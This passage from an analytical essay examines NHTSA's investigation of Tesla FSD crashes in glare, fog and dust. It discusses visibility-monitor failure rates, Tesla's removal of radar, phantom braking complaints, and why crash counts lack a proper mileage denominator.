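Each of the two failures occurs in 5.9% of approaches. Multiplying the rates predicts 3.5 joint failures per 1,000 approaches, but there are about 32, nine times as many. Nearly all of them come from the 5% of approaches with deceptive glare. Testing the monitor on another 100,000 images of obvious haze would not reveal the problem, because the monitor works well there.

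A monitor that used other information, such as a radar return that contradicts the camera, would not depend on the same patch of the image. NHTSA has asked Tesla how its monitor identifies an obstruction, for example from the network's confidence or from the status of the sensors. If it uses the network's confidence, it cannot detect an error when the network confidently reports an empty road. A visibility monitor also does little to catch misses in clear weather, when the images are fine and only the network is wrong, so $P(A \mid E)$ is close to one for those errors.

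The nine crashes support this explanation but don't measure how strong the effect is. When the monitor warns in time and the driver brakes, there is usually no crash to investigate. Even if the monitor caught 99% of dangerous situations, most of the crashes investigated would come from the 1% it missed. A monitor that failed in every crash reviewed may therefore have a false acceptance rate anywhere from very low to nearly 100%.

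### Tesla's updates

Tesla began to develop an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to the agency, Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The update would probably not have changed the other six, and affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but its concern covers both the original monitor and the updated one.

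In 2024 Tesla also changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a quieter alert can raise the third factor in the product, even if the monitor detects poor visibility as often as before.

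According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation glare causes in its camera images. If true, this would lower $P(E)$ in glare and remove one common cause of joint failures. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for Tesla's assessment of whether the capability would have helped in each crash. Fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

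*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) reports that FSD V15, released in November 2026, adjusts speed differently in bad weather. The article is weak evidence because it carries a notice that AI generated it. Slowing down would still be sensible, because it shortens the stopping distance even when the monitor's warning comes late.

### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defends removing radar on safety grounds. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reproduces messages in which he wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". He expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras with the radar then available. He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on pure vision, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's decision, replies that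 such radars are now common. Newsday reports that Musk has also dismissed lidar as unnecessary.

Removing radar could reduce errors averaged over all driving, because a radar that often reports a bridge or a metal sign as an obstacle can make the combined estimate worse if the software can't tell when the radar is reliable. But for the joint failures in glare, average accuracy matters less than whether another sensor detects what the cameras miss. Suppose radar makes the estimate slightly worse in 99% of driving but detects the car ahead in most of the remaining 1%, when the cameras can't. Removing it would improve the average estimate but take away the only sensor that might have revealed the cameras' error in the most dangerous conditions. Testing could show whether Tesla's old radar was good enough to do this, but the company hasn't made its answer public.

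Tesla may have examined the limits of camera-only driving. During the first phase of NHTSA's investigation, the company gave the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of those limits and has requested the test records behind it. Electrek infers from the title that the document shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. That is plausible, but the title is weak evidence of what the analysis found, and nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA has described it.

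### Braking for nothing

The same cars have also produced the opposite error, braking suddenly on an empty road. NHTSA opened an investigation into this problem in Teslas in February 2022, after 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars, of which about 25,900, or 3.7%, had reports of the problem. The agency dated the closure 29 June 2026 and announced it on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

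Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead that could explain it. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, so in at least some of these events the car was probably braking for objects that weren't there. Tesla's data also showed some behaviour that coincided with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This casts some doubt on the claim that removing radar made perception less noisy, at least for the first version of the camera-only system.

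Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA found no collisions, called the demonstrated hazard low and closed the case. It added that closing an investigation is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

These counts are better evidence about harm than about perception. With no crash among 25,900 cars, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of about one crash per 8,600 cars with reports, assuming that the cars are independent trials and that any crash would have entered the data. The denominator comes from counting harmless events, and the visibility crashes lack one because hardly anyone reports a drive through glare in which the monitor stayed silent and nothing happened.

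The fall in reports is weaker evidence that needless braking has become less common. The investigation covered a fixed group of 2021 and 2022 models, so the decline doesn't come from counting different models. But owners may have got used to the braking, stopped using the system or lost interest in complaining. NHTSA noted that complaints had coincided with a recall, press coverage and the opening of the investigation.

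Reducing false detections can also increase missed ones. Raising a detector's confidence threshold makes it report fewer shadows as obstacles, but it may also miss a car that glare has reduced to a faint outline. A higher threshold would be an easy way to fix the braking complaints, but it would worsen the visibility crashes. No public evidence shows that Tesla made this change. In the July letter, NHTSA asked about every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking related to poor visibility, and about any accompanying increase in missed detections.

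Stopping can also cause harm. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two deaths in US crashes involving Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether a ghost object, an alert or something else had stopped the cars. Whatever the cause, a safety bound needs a separate term for the harm from stopping in a live lane after a rejection.

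### What a count of crashes establishes

Nine crashes show that the failure happens on real roads and in several kinds of poor visibility, but not how often it happens. The 3.2 million cars in the United States that have ever had FSD activated are the wrong denominator for a rate, because they include cars whose owners used it only once, in clear weather.

The right denominator is the distance cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. If it was ten million miles, nine crashes mean about one per 1.1 million miles. If it was a billion, they mean about one per 111 million. The distance is not public, and federal crash reporting doesn't require manufacturers to submit how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel (letter published by Senator Markey's office, 2026).

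The numerator is uncertain too. Even with perfect reporting, a count of nine crashes is compatible with an expected number between about four and 17, if crashes occur independently. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting in parts of the period. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

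The count also depends on how a crash "with FSD" is defined. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA included crashes if FSD was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, but in 2026 it used 15 seconds. Tesla uses five seconds in its own safety statistics, according to Senator Markey's office. If a driver takes over in fog ten seconds before hitting something, the crash counts under both of NHTSA's definitions but not under Tesla's.

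The increase from four crashes to nine doesn't show that the system got worse, because investigators looked harder, the list of models grew and more time passed. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, by Hill and Parkinson (2026), adds three fatal crashes from federal records, but redactions again limit what the public can learn about them.

A good safety record for the whole fleet would not settle the matter either. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in glare, fog or dust, and each mile there carries 50 times the usual risk. Relative to a fleet that always drives at the usual risk, the average is

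$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 50 = 1.49$$

If 1% of driving happens in poor visibility, and each of those miles is 50 times as dangerous as a mile in good visibility, the average crash risk per mile is only about half again as high as it would be in good visibility alone. About a third of all crashes would happen in that 1% of driving. A company could offset the whole increase by halving the risk of driving in good visibility, without making driving in fog any safer.

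Musk has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes with FSD, according to Senator Markey's office. The senators dispute the figure, partly because it compares airbag deployments in Teslas with federal data on tow-away crashes, many of which are milder. If the figure is right, the fleet's average risk is 0.15 times that of human drivers. In the example above, the risk would then be 0.10 times the human average in good visibility and about five times that average in poor visibility. Human drivers crash more often in fog too, so a fair comparison would need their rate in the same conditions.

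### The missing numbers

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests that cover many of the numbers needed for a better estimate. It asked for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how much time passes between an obstruction appearing, being detected and triggering the alert. For two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it asked for the counts of correct and wrong decisions, the alarm thresholds and the number of test examples with fog, glare or dust.

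These counts would give the monitor's error rate on labelled images. The bound depends on the monitor's error rate when FSD misses a vehicle, so someone would have to check whether the monitor had warned in time for each missed vehicle. The agency also asked for monthly distances by driving mode and model, but not by visibility. Investigators could therefore only divide crashes in poor visibility by all FSD miles, and the result would be low simply because most driving is in good visibility.

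Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those about the individual crashes, "Radar Saves Us" and the trade-off with false braking. On 5 December, 试驾备忘录 described the investigation as still ongoing.

The answers may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply secret permanently, including its internal analysis of how effective FSD is, arguing that competitors could use the information to improve their own cars. Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later reply, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version exists.
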